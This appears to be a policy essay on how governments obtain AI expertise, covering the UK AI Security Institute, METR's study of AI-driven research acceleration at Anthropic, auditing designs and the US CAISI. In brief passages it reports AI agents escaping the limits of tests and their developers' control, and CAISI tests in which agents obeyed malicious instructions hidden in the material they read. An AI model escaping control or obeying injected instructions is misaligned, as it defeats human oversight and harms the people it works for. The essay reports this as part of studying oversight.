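Civil service pay would normally make such hiring very difficult, so the institute adds a "technical talent allowance" to an ordinary salary. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, a copy of one of the institute's job advertisements, lists packages from £65,000 to £145,000. At the top level, the base salary is £68,770 and the allowance is £76,230, more than half of the total. The post is outside the government's standard pay framework for digital jobs. The institute also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension, almost £20,000 a year at the top level.

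These are good salaries by public standards. In October 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, offered £96,000 to £115,000 for a senior research post (*Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*). But the Cabinet Office was willing to pay more than the AI Security Institute's top package for someone to promote the use of AI across departments, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (2026).

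Leading AI companies pay far more. In 2025 Anthropic advertised research jobs in London at well over £200,000 a year, plus shares. The institute's pay seems not to have risen while companies competed for researchers. A 2024 advertisement offered up to £135,000 at the second-highest level, and a 2025 one, IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, gave the same maximum.

The institute has to attract people with things other than money. On its recruitment page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, it offers early access to several companies' models, "ample compute", chances to publish, and research without pressure to produce something for sale. It can sponsor visas and hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs. However, the highest security clearance usually requires at least ten years' residence in Britain, so many foreign researchers could join the institute but not work on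 its most secret projects.

The offer has attracted experienced people. Senior staff have come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the University of Oxford and the intelligence services. Jade Leung, for example, led OpenAI's governance team before becoming the institute's chief technology officer. Sharing a professional background with company staff helps testers understand what companies tell them, but it also raises a question about their independence.

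Keeping people may be harder than attracting them. The institute does not seem to publish figures for how long its staff stay, but it has filled some posts for short terms from the start. In 2024 it advertised a technical job as a loan or secondment of 12 to 24 months. Short terms make it easier for researchers to leave a company or university temporarily, but someone who needs five months to build one test will build only a few before leaving.

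The AI Security Institute's leadership has changed rapidly. In mid-2026 it had an interim director from the intelligence agency GCHQ, with Leung as chief technology officer and Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist. In October the institute invited people to express interest in the job of research director. By the end of November it had two new directors, Leung had given up her full-time post, and the recruitment page listed Irving as the former chief scientist.

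Pay does not explain all of this. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes Leung's change of role to personal circumstances, and she stayed on as part-time vice-chair. An institute that depends on practical judgement loses some of it each time a senior researcher leaves, whatever the reason.

Computing power is the other scarce resource. Twelve runs on a cyber range need little computing, but training a model further or studying its internal workings takes much more, and a public laboratory may end up relying on companies for it. Under the Treasury's October package, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic will give a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from the AI Security Institute, up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The government is putting £100 million into the lab itself.

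### The letter of 29 November

The institute's clearest involvement in high-level politics so far came on 29 November 2026, when its two directors wrote Burnham a four-page letter about the use of AI to build AI (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They reported that companies were already using AI to develop their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up the work. They said it was highly uncertain how far the process would go, and whether AI might eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement, which is known as recursive self-improvement.

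Their main warning was that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they wrote that they "remain highly uncertain". They were more definite about the methods for keeping AI safe, which they said had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They knew of no reliable evidence that those methods would be adequate for much more capable systems.

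Some of the evidence in the letter came from the companies, including two figures that Faisal reports. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares. Anthropic estimated that AI had led 26% of its research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Testing a finished model cannot reveal how a company used AI to make it, so the directors still relied partly on the companies' own accounts of the subject that worried them most.

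Burnham read out two passages from the letter the next day before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the House of Commons' other committees. He then explained a cautious passage in firmer terms, saying that the prospect of recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), the official transcript, shows this as Burnham's own comment on the letter, but a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times attributed it to the institute.

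Burnham also set out four principles, which the government called guardrails, for an international agreement:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

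He told the committee that the independent experts might work inside the companies, an idea the published summary leaves out. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives the practical steps. Burnham would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety while it led the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The institute would publish details of proposed international standards before the G20's December meeting in Miami. The government asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, but placed no new duty on them.

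### How much the letter changed

Earlier events make it unlikely that the letter caused the announcement, even though the announcement followed within a day. Burnham had said in September that AI would be at the top of the G20 agenda, and the extra money for the institute came in October. About two weeks before the hearing, a committee report had proposed similar principles. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who questioned Burnham about AI, described the report as his committee's own and published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

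Pressure grew in the last few days before the hearing. On Friday 27 November, attackers disrupted the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, and the government believed they had used AI. The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. On Saturday, before the date on the letter, Burnham telephoned Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, and asked them what governments should do.

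Burnham did not give the letter sole credit. When Byrne pressed him, he said the statement came from conversations with the leading companies, from the institute and from talks with other leaders. Some people at the companies had told him that government needed to intervene. He also said he had taken "considerable advice" before he spoke.

The letter is therefore best seen mainly as justification, one of the uses of research that Carol Weiss described. Burnham probably knew most of what he was going to announce by the time it arrived, and it gave him an authoritative text to quote. The institute as a whole may well have had more influence than its letter. Its staff were in contact with the prime minister's office throughout, and they tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, so officials could have known about the cyber result weeks before its publication on 1 December. If the staff's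 advice helped persuade Burnham that AI was advancing faster than he had thought, it influenced how he understood the problem. Dated briefings and early drafts of the four guardrails would help show whether this happened.

### Testing by permission

The most obvious objection to the institute is that it works only with companies' consent. They may refuse it access or give it too little time, and it cannot stop them from releasing a model it considers dangerous. For example, the institute's testers had an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, OpenAI launched the model shortly afterwards, and the public learned of the institute's cyber findings about two weeks after the launch. In October, as calls for regulation grew, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose.

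Supporters can answer that the institute's purpose is to inform decisions made by other parts of the state. The cyber result stopped nothing, but it was still useful because the National Cyber Security Centre used it to urge organisations to reassess their defences. Relying on companies' consent also has advantages. A company may show more to testers who want to understand its model than to inspectors looking for a breach, and the institute could begin work in 2023 without waiting for Parliament to pass a law.

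The institute can test some models without a company's permission, because anyone can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer publishes the numbers that make it work. In tests reported by the institute, recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute could therefore learn a good deal about what criminals will soon be able to use, even if every company stopped cooperating. But it would lose its early warning, because only a company can supply an unreleased model or one with its safeguards off.

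The objection is strongest where the institute needs to know what happens inside a company. At the hearing, Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report about the company's use of AI. He asked whether the companies would go along with Burnham's principles. Burnham could only reply that he had been talking to them and that some were worried themselves. Voluntary access works well while a company's interests roughly match the government's, but it does not guarantee access to the information the company most wants to keep to itself.

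Members of Parliament have had trouble getting information too. In March 2026 a written question asked how the institute would receive systematic reports of incidents involving AI in critical infrastructure. Narayan's answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), began by describing the institute's collaboration with leading developers. After several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test in July, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had to write to the minister for an update in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). In September the Business and Trade Committee complained that the institute had taken almost two months to respond properly to a request for a meeting. Unlike OTA, the institute serves ministers, so Parliament gets its expertise only indirectly.

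The objection shows that a laboratory alone cannot control what companies release, but not that a government can manage without one. A regulator with the power to block a model would still need people who could test it, as the European Union's AI Office does now that it has legal powers over developers. Burnham's third guardrail, independent checking, requires both the skill to test a model and a dependable right of access to it. Britain has built much of that skill but is still asking for access.

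### Other national institutes

Several governments have followed Britain's example, though few have built a laboratory on the same scale. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* notes that there are more such institutes than three years ago. Some countries set up a new office, while others gave the job to an existing research centre or linked several bodies together. The table shows each institute's form at its founding and the later changes to the American one. Some of the others may also have changed since.

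| Country | Start | Form |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2023 | Testing centre in the Commerce Department; on its third name since autumn 2026 |
| Japan | February 2024 | Office hosted by a government technology agency |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Part of a state electronics research institute |
| Canada | November 2024 | Government institute with C$50 million over five years |
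| France | January 2025 | Partnership of existing state bodies, with no separate legal status |
| India | Announced January 2025 | Network of universities and other partners |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Government institute, planned to open in early 2026 |

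## The case for keeping expertise outside government

The AI Security Institute depends on ministers for its budget, pay scale and existence. People who would keep expertise outside government think every official body has this weakness, however good its staff. A university, academy or private evaluator can pay a specialist the market rate without an exemption from civil service rules. It can start work without a charter or an appropriation, and officials who find its work poor can go to a competitor.

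Outside bodies can also survive elections that end official ones. Republicans closed OTA within nine months of taking over Congress, and President Obama dissolved his predecessor's bioethics council, but the National Academy of Sciences has lasted since 1863. The Academy is only one case, and private institutes also close when their donors lose interest. The argument is stronger for a whole field than for any one institute, because a politician can't easily shut down a dozen independent groups.

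Outside expertise takes several forms, which differ in who pays and who controls what the public learns.

| Form | Who pays | Who picks the experts | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists whom legislators consult directly | Usually the scientists' employers | The legislators | The legislators, unless the hearing is public |
| National academies under contract | The government | The academy | Usually the academy |
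| Private regulators licensed by the state | The company under review | The company, from a licensed list | Depends on the law and the licence |
| Non-profit evaluators | Mostly donors | The company, by granting access | The evaluator, subject to any redactions |
| Self-policing | The company | The company | The company |

### What Congress used after OTA

When OTA closed, some Republicans argued that members of Congress could ask scientists themselves. Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House, favoured one-to-one meetings between members and leading scientists, according to Chris Mooney's *The Republican War on Science* (2005). Such meetings are quick and cost almost nothing, and they may reach legislators who would never read a long report. Committees do something similar when they call witnesses. In September 2026, for example, the president of METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates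 frontier AI models, gave the Senate written testimony about AI agents that had escaped their developers' control.

A legislator who is new to a subject has difficulty knowing whom to ask, and tends to meet people who are famous, well connected or already on the same side. OTA used to help by assembling panels of people who disagreed. The study of committee witnesses that Mclaren summarised suggests Congress missed this help.

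Congress and the agencies could pay the National Academies for longer studies. The Institute of Medicine's review of the RAC shows how well this can work when the question is narrow and the agency asking it is ready to act. But an academy panel usually seeks a consensus and recommends a policy. OTA did neither, so its reports were more useful to parties with different goals.

Much of the remaining work stayed inside Congress. The Congressional Research Service answered members' questions, and Congress's auditors published a pilot technology assessment on biometric border checks in 2002. The auditors published a few more assessments before opening their science and technology office in 2019. Congress would have had less reason to expand its in-house staff if outside experts had been meeting its needs.

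A private institute could have taken over OTA's work and hired the same analysts, but it would have struggled to find a suitable sponsor. The Scientist noted that OTA released its finished reports to Congress and the public at the same time. To do the same, a private institute would have needed someone to pay for reports that everybody else could read for free. The likeliest sponsors were companies and campaign groups with a stake in the findings. If Bimber is right that OTA stayed neutral because rival politicians shared control of it, an institute with one dominant sponsor would have lacked that incentive to stay neutral.

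Congress could have given such an institute a long contract and a bipartisan board. But it would then have depended on the annual spending bills that ended OTA, and it would still have needed a new law to get OTA's power to obtain information from executive agencies.

### Regulation as a licensed service

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more ambitious use of outside experts in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They think that governments lack the knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to voters. Under their plan, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate. Private regulators develop ways to achieve those outcomes and apply for licences. The government requires each AI company to buy the services of a licensed regulator, and it can withdraw a licence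 if the regulator's methods fail.

Competition is supposed to make the private regulators inventive. They could pay for scarce specialists out of fees and change their methods without waiting for a legislature. But they might also compete to be lenient, because the companies they regulate are their customers. Hadfield and Clark would have the government supervise the regulators to prevent this.

A large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that outside experts can favour the firms that pay them, and that supervision can reduce this bias. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors whom the factories chose and paid often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers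 and the state regulator instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

The auditors in both groups came from the private sector, so the improvement resulted from changing who chose them, who paid them and who checked their work. Copying the system for frontier AI would be harder. A technician can remeasure chimney smoke with a standard instrument, but no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, makes this point in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), and worries that people are talking about "auditing" AI companies before the science can support it.

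### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's 2026 study of Anthropic is the best test so far of what a non-profit evaluator can find out. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team's effort was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

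METR called its access to Anthropic's internal data "unprecedented" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic showed the team measures of its training process and computing power, forecasts for a future model, and unreleased models' scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). But Anthropic could refuse individual requests, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor was given the chance. Its work was therefore closer to an audit of the company's records than to the UK AI Security Institute's hands-on testing.

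The results came out on 5 November, a week after the fieldwork ended, which supports the claim that outside bodies can move fast. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The published evidence rests mainly on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. The public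 figures make some acceleration likely, but they are not enough to confirm that the pace has doubled.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers have to take this finding largely on trust because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

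### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the team found most informative. Liam Byrne raised the report with Andy Burnham in Parliament later that month.

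According to METR, Anthropic said it made the redactions because competitors could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The reason is plausible, since a method that doubles the pace of AI research would be valuable to competitors, and publishing it could increase the risk METR was studying. But a company with the right to redact could also hide facts that are merely embarrassing, and outsiders could not tell the difference. METR (2025) had judged the redactions in an earlier Anthropic risk report justified on balance. This time it recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and warned that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

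METR's conclusions look independent. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same report, it said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which had both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

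Five days after that review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. METR's criticism may have contributed, though the company could have been about to reach the same view anyway.

METR had much less control over its evidence than over its conclusions. Partway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promised to use evaluators who hold no shares in it and do not depend on it financially or operationally. But six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on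 equipment it supplies, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and the company can end the arrangement.

Personal ties create another risk. One member of the METR team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague with no such conflict review that person's work. Moving expertise outside government does not remove these conflicts, but a government laboratory that recruits from the same small field would face similar ones.

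### Three designs for outside checks

The weakest of three current American designs covers the most important companies. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). The signatories agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all of this. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

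The accord is therefore mostly self-policing. Asked about regulation that day, Trump spoke of "tremendous self-regulation" and said the Justice Department and the FBI could deal with wrongdoing, according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Six weeks later the administration still had not explained how it would monitor the companies, ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Anthropic cited the accord when it announced METR's access in October, but METR had started work there almost seven weeks before the signing, so the accord cannot have prompted that study. It may still encourage other companies to allow similar studies.

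Illinois has gone furthest in making outside checks compulsory. Under a law signed in July 2026, large frontier developers will need an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law of its kind. Developers cannot legally skip an audit in a year when the results might be unwelcome. The drawback is the wait until 2028. If METR's central estimate holds, Anthropic's models will by then have made progress that would have taken more than two years at the old pace.

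The third design is a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and that Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, and Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part. The bill could affect audits like those in Illinois, depending on the new wording.

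Doing without licences has some merit while methods are unsettled. An early licensing scheme might fix today's tests in place, and its cost might exclude small non-profits such as METR. But Hadfield and Clark's plan depends on licences, because the threat of losing one discourages a private regulator from going easy on its customers. Without licences, a company could hire a lenient evaluator, and no official could bar that evaluator from further work. The court test would also require the government to have strong evidence about a particular model, which an outside evaluator bound by a company's redactions might not be free to provide.

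### Choosing and checking the experts

Each of these designs eventually requires a public official to judge an outside expert's work. Critics object that a government without its own experts cannot do this, because it cannot tell a rigorous evaluator from a persuasive one or notice when a report leaves out the important question. The objection also applies to Hadfield and Clark's plan, since someone in government has to set the outcomes, grant the licences and recognise when a regulator's methods have stopped working.

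A defender of outside expertise could reply that judges and juries regularly choose between rival experts without being experts. Governments could likewise commission a second opinion, or ask an academy to review the first. This is a good answer when there is time for a review and both sides can see the same evidence. METR's study met neither condition. An academy review lasting a year or more would be out of date on publication at the pace METR described, and the redactions prevented other researchers from checking the study's main conclusion.

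Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. A subpoena, which no private evaluator could issue, would give Congress the redacted material. But legislators would then have estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on technical assumptions about how hard the tasks are. They would need advisers who could judge which assumptions were reasonable and who did not hope to work with Anthropic again. There could be far fewer of these advisers than a national laboratory employs, but at least some would have to work for Congress.

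## Does closeness to the head of government help? Presidential advisers and the US AI centre

People who agree that a government needs its own experts disagree about where to put them. Some want them close to the president or prime minister. A leader hears from dozens of agencies, and a specialist several levels down in a department may learn of a decision only after the leader has made it. An adviser in the White House can raise a problem early, gets quicker answers from other officials, and can ask the president to defend the budget.

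Others think that being close to a leader helps advisers get heard but also makes it easier for the leader to interfere. Bruce Bimber's theory about OTA supports this view, because a president's adviser has only one client, who can keep an unwelcome report secret or replace its author.

There is evidence for and against keeping advisers close to the head of government in the history of the President's Science Advisory Committee, a group of scientists who worked part-time for four presidents between 1957 and 1973. The US AI centre, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, started much further from the president and began moving towards the White House in 2026.

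### Eisenhower's scientists

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and many Americans feared that their country had fallen behind. President Eisenhower already had a committee of scientific advisers, which Truman had created in 1951, but it belonged to an office that planned for wartime mobilisation. In November Eisenhower moved the committee into the White House and appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his full-time science adviser. Most of the committee's members were physical scientists or engineers who kept their jobs in universities and industry.

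The committee soon influenced two large decisions. The armed services wanted to run the space programme, but Killian and his colleagues favoured a civilian agency built around an existing aeronautics research body. Eisenhower approved that plan in March 1958, and NASA opened in October. In April the committee advised him that a halt to nuclear testing would be in America's interest. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which made the bombs, had been telling him the opposite. Later that month he proposed technical talks with the Soviet Union on how to detect secret tests, and experts from both sides met in Geneva in July.

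Killian could take such advice straight to the president without first winning over the departments that opposed it. But Eisenhower was also unusually receptive, because he distrusted the armed services' claims about what they needed and wanted a second opinion from people with no stake in which weapons were bought.

Kennedy used the committee in a similar way after Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) described the damage that pesticides did to wildlife. Chemical manufacturers attacked the book, but the committee's report, which Kennedy published in May 1963, largely supported Carson and called for an eventual end to the use of long-lasting poisons such as DDT.

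### Dissent and abolition

The committee mattered less by the late 1960s. The Pentagon had more scientists of its own, and the Vietnam War had turned many academics against the government. In January 1967 President Johnson asked the current and former White House science advisers whether a defence against a Soviet missile attack would work, and they told him it would not. That September his administration announced a smaller system, officially meant to defend against China.

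Two physicists who had served on the committee, Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, argued against missile defence in *Scientific American* in March 1968. They explained how an attacker could defeat it with decoys and other inexpensive countermeasures. After Nixon announced a revised system in 1969, several former science advisers testified against it in Congress. In August an amendment to block the system failed on a tied Senate vote.

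The dispute over supersonic aircraft was more awkward because it involved a serving member. In 1969 Garwin chaired a panel that reviewed government support for a supersonic airliner and recommended ending that support. Nixon kept the report secret and continued the project. In 1970 Garwin, who was back on the committee, testified to Congress against the aircraft, using only public information. Congress stopped the funding in March 1971.

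Campaigners had meanwhile sued for the report under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Soucie v. David* (1971), a federal appeals court ruled that the Act applied to the White House science office because the office did more than advise the president. The administration released the report that August, five months after the vote.

Nixon's staff regarded Garwin's testimony as disloyal, and they had a point. Presidents will not ask for frank advice if they expect the adviser to campaign against them. But the administration was asking Congress to pay for the aircraft and had withheld the most relevant study. Garwin kept the study's contents confidential and gave Congress his own opinion as a physicist, which seems a fair compromise.

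After winning re-election in 1972, Nixon accepted the resignations of the committee's members and did not replace them. In January 1973 he proposed to abolish the White House science office too, and gave the job of science adviser to the director of the National Science Foundation. The official reason was to reduce the size of the White House, and he did abolish other offices in the same plan. Henry Kissinger's national security staff had also already taken over much of the work on weapons. Still, the public dissent had given Nixon a strong reason to want these advisers gone.

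The committee was as close to the president in 1972 as it had been in 1958, so closeness alone cannot explain its influence. Closeness gave it power when the president wanted its advice, but also made it easy for a president who didn't to abolish it. Congress created a new White House science office by statute in 1976, and a presidential committee of outside advisers returned in 1990.

### A testing centre inside a standards agency

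The Biden administration put its AI testers at some distance from the White House. In November 2023 the Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards but does not regulate companies. NIST was therefore a plausible place for a body that would need companies to give it access to the models it tested. When the department announced the institute's leadership team, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called its members the best in their fields. One of them was Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on making language models do what people intend.

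In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their main new models before and after release. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of one model from each company. The companies took part voluntarily, and the institute had not been created by statute.

Donald Trump's return to office put the institute's future in doubt. In February 2025, when NIST was expecting heavy job losses, the head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned that abolishing the institute would do nothing to make American companies more competitive (Fortune, 2025). The institute survived, but in June Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he announced (quoted in Mitchell,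 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). He was referring to rules he thought earlier officials had imposed in the name of national security.

The renamed centre kept testing models, and its best-known publication, in September 2025, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. The testers gave AI agents ordinary tasks but hid malicious instructions in the material the agents had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American agents to obey those instructions. The result was useful to any business choosing a model. It also suited an administration that wanted the world to buy American AI, so we can infer little from its publication about how freely the centre could have published an unwelcome result.

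By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements that month with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Companies often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, and specialists from other agencies could join the tests, including in classified settings. A spokesperson told Axios that the 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated terms (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)).

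The centre did all this on very little money. Congress provides $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's budget, according to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a mid-2026 article on the AI policy news site Transformer, put the centre's funds for the year at about $15 million. The difference is a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years. Transformer also reported that the British institute had more than three times as many staff.

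### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the centre, but he left within days. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and told Mitchell that the department had decided to move in a different direction. According to MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology, The Washington Post reported that Burns was asked to resign. Transformer reported that the White House had stepped in to remove him on his fourth day.

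Transformer attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had responded by declaring it a risk to the military's supply chain. No official has confirmed that this was why Burns lost the job. Officials could legitimately have hesitated to let a recent Anthropic employee test its competitors' models, but they knew where he had worked when they chose him.

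His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall had also held research posts in the Navy and worked at MITRE, a non-profit that does technical work for the government (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). He was clearly qualified to run a scientific office, though he had less experience of frontier AI than Burns.

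Within a week of announcing the three new testing agreements, the Commerce Department deleted the announcement from its website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the page showed an error and later redirected visitors to the centre's site. The department gave no explanation, according to Transformer. Nothing suggests the agreements themselves had ended.

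Fall resigned in July, after about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure and named Arvind Raman, NIST's director, as acting head of the centre. An unnamed Commerce official said that Fall's appointment had always been temporary (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)), but the department's April statement had called him the "next Director" and mentioned no time limit. Officials expected to announce a successor within weeks, but the centre still had no permanent director in early November.

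### The end of public reports

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. It asked companies to voluntarily give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before a wider release. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were to develop a classified process for measuring what models could do in a cyberattack, so the centre was not in charge of the most sensitive tests. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, pointed out that the cybersecurity agency had lost a third of its staff under Trump, including nearly all its senior career officials.

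A week later The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story and names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The officials were worried that people could use advanced models to mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Some colleagues objected that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. Asked for comment, a White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

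Officials had a reasonable concern that a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help someone repeat the attack. But testers can publish the result without the method, as the UK AI Security Institute does with its cyber ranges. The instruction also seems to have covered all the centre's model reviews, including those of Chinese models that anyone can already download and test.

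Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let the centre resume publishing. In his letter of 30 June, reproduced in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he praised the NSA and accepted that some findings might have to stay secret. He argued that open results helped other researchers and warned businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. Budd supported the administration's AI policy, which makes his complaint hard to dismiss as partisan. In August, Congress began asking about the missing reports, according to the Associated Press.

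The reports have not resumed, though a little related work has appeared. In late October, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of using AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the centre. Others can use a benchmark to test models, but it does not replace the centre's own findings about particular models.

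### A large decision without the centre

The events of June also showed how little the centre's tests mattered in a crisis. Lutnick, who ran the department to which the centre belonged, imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led the company to take its Fable and Mythos models offline. The controls were the strongest action the government had taken against an AI model. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) called the result a licensing regime that could eventually extend to other companies.

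The centre appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. But Transformer concluded that these evaluations had little effect on the outcome, and attributed the decision to a struggle among Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks, business leaders and others the president listens to. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to help reopen access to the models.

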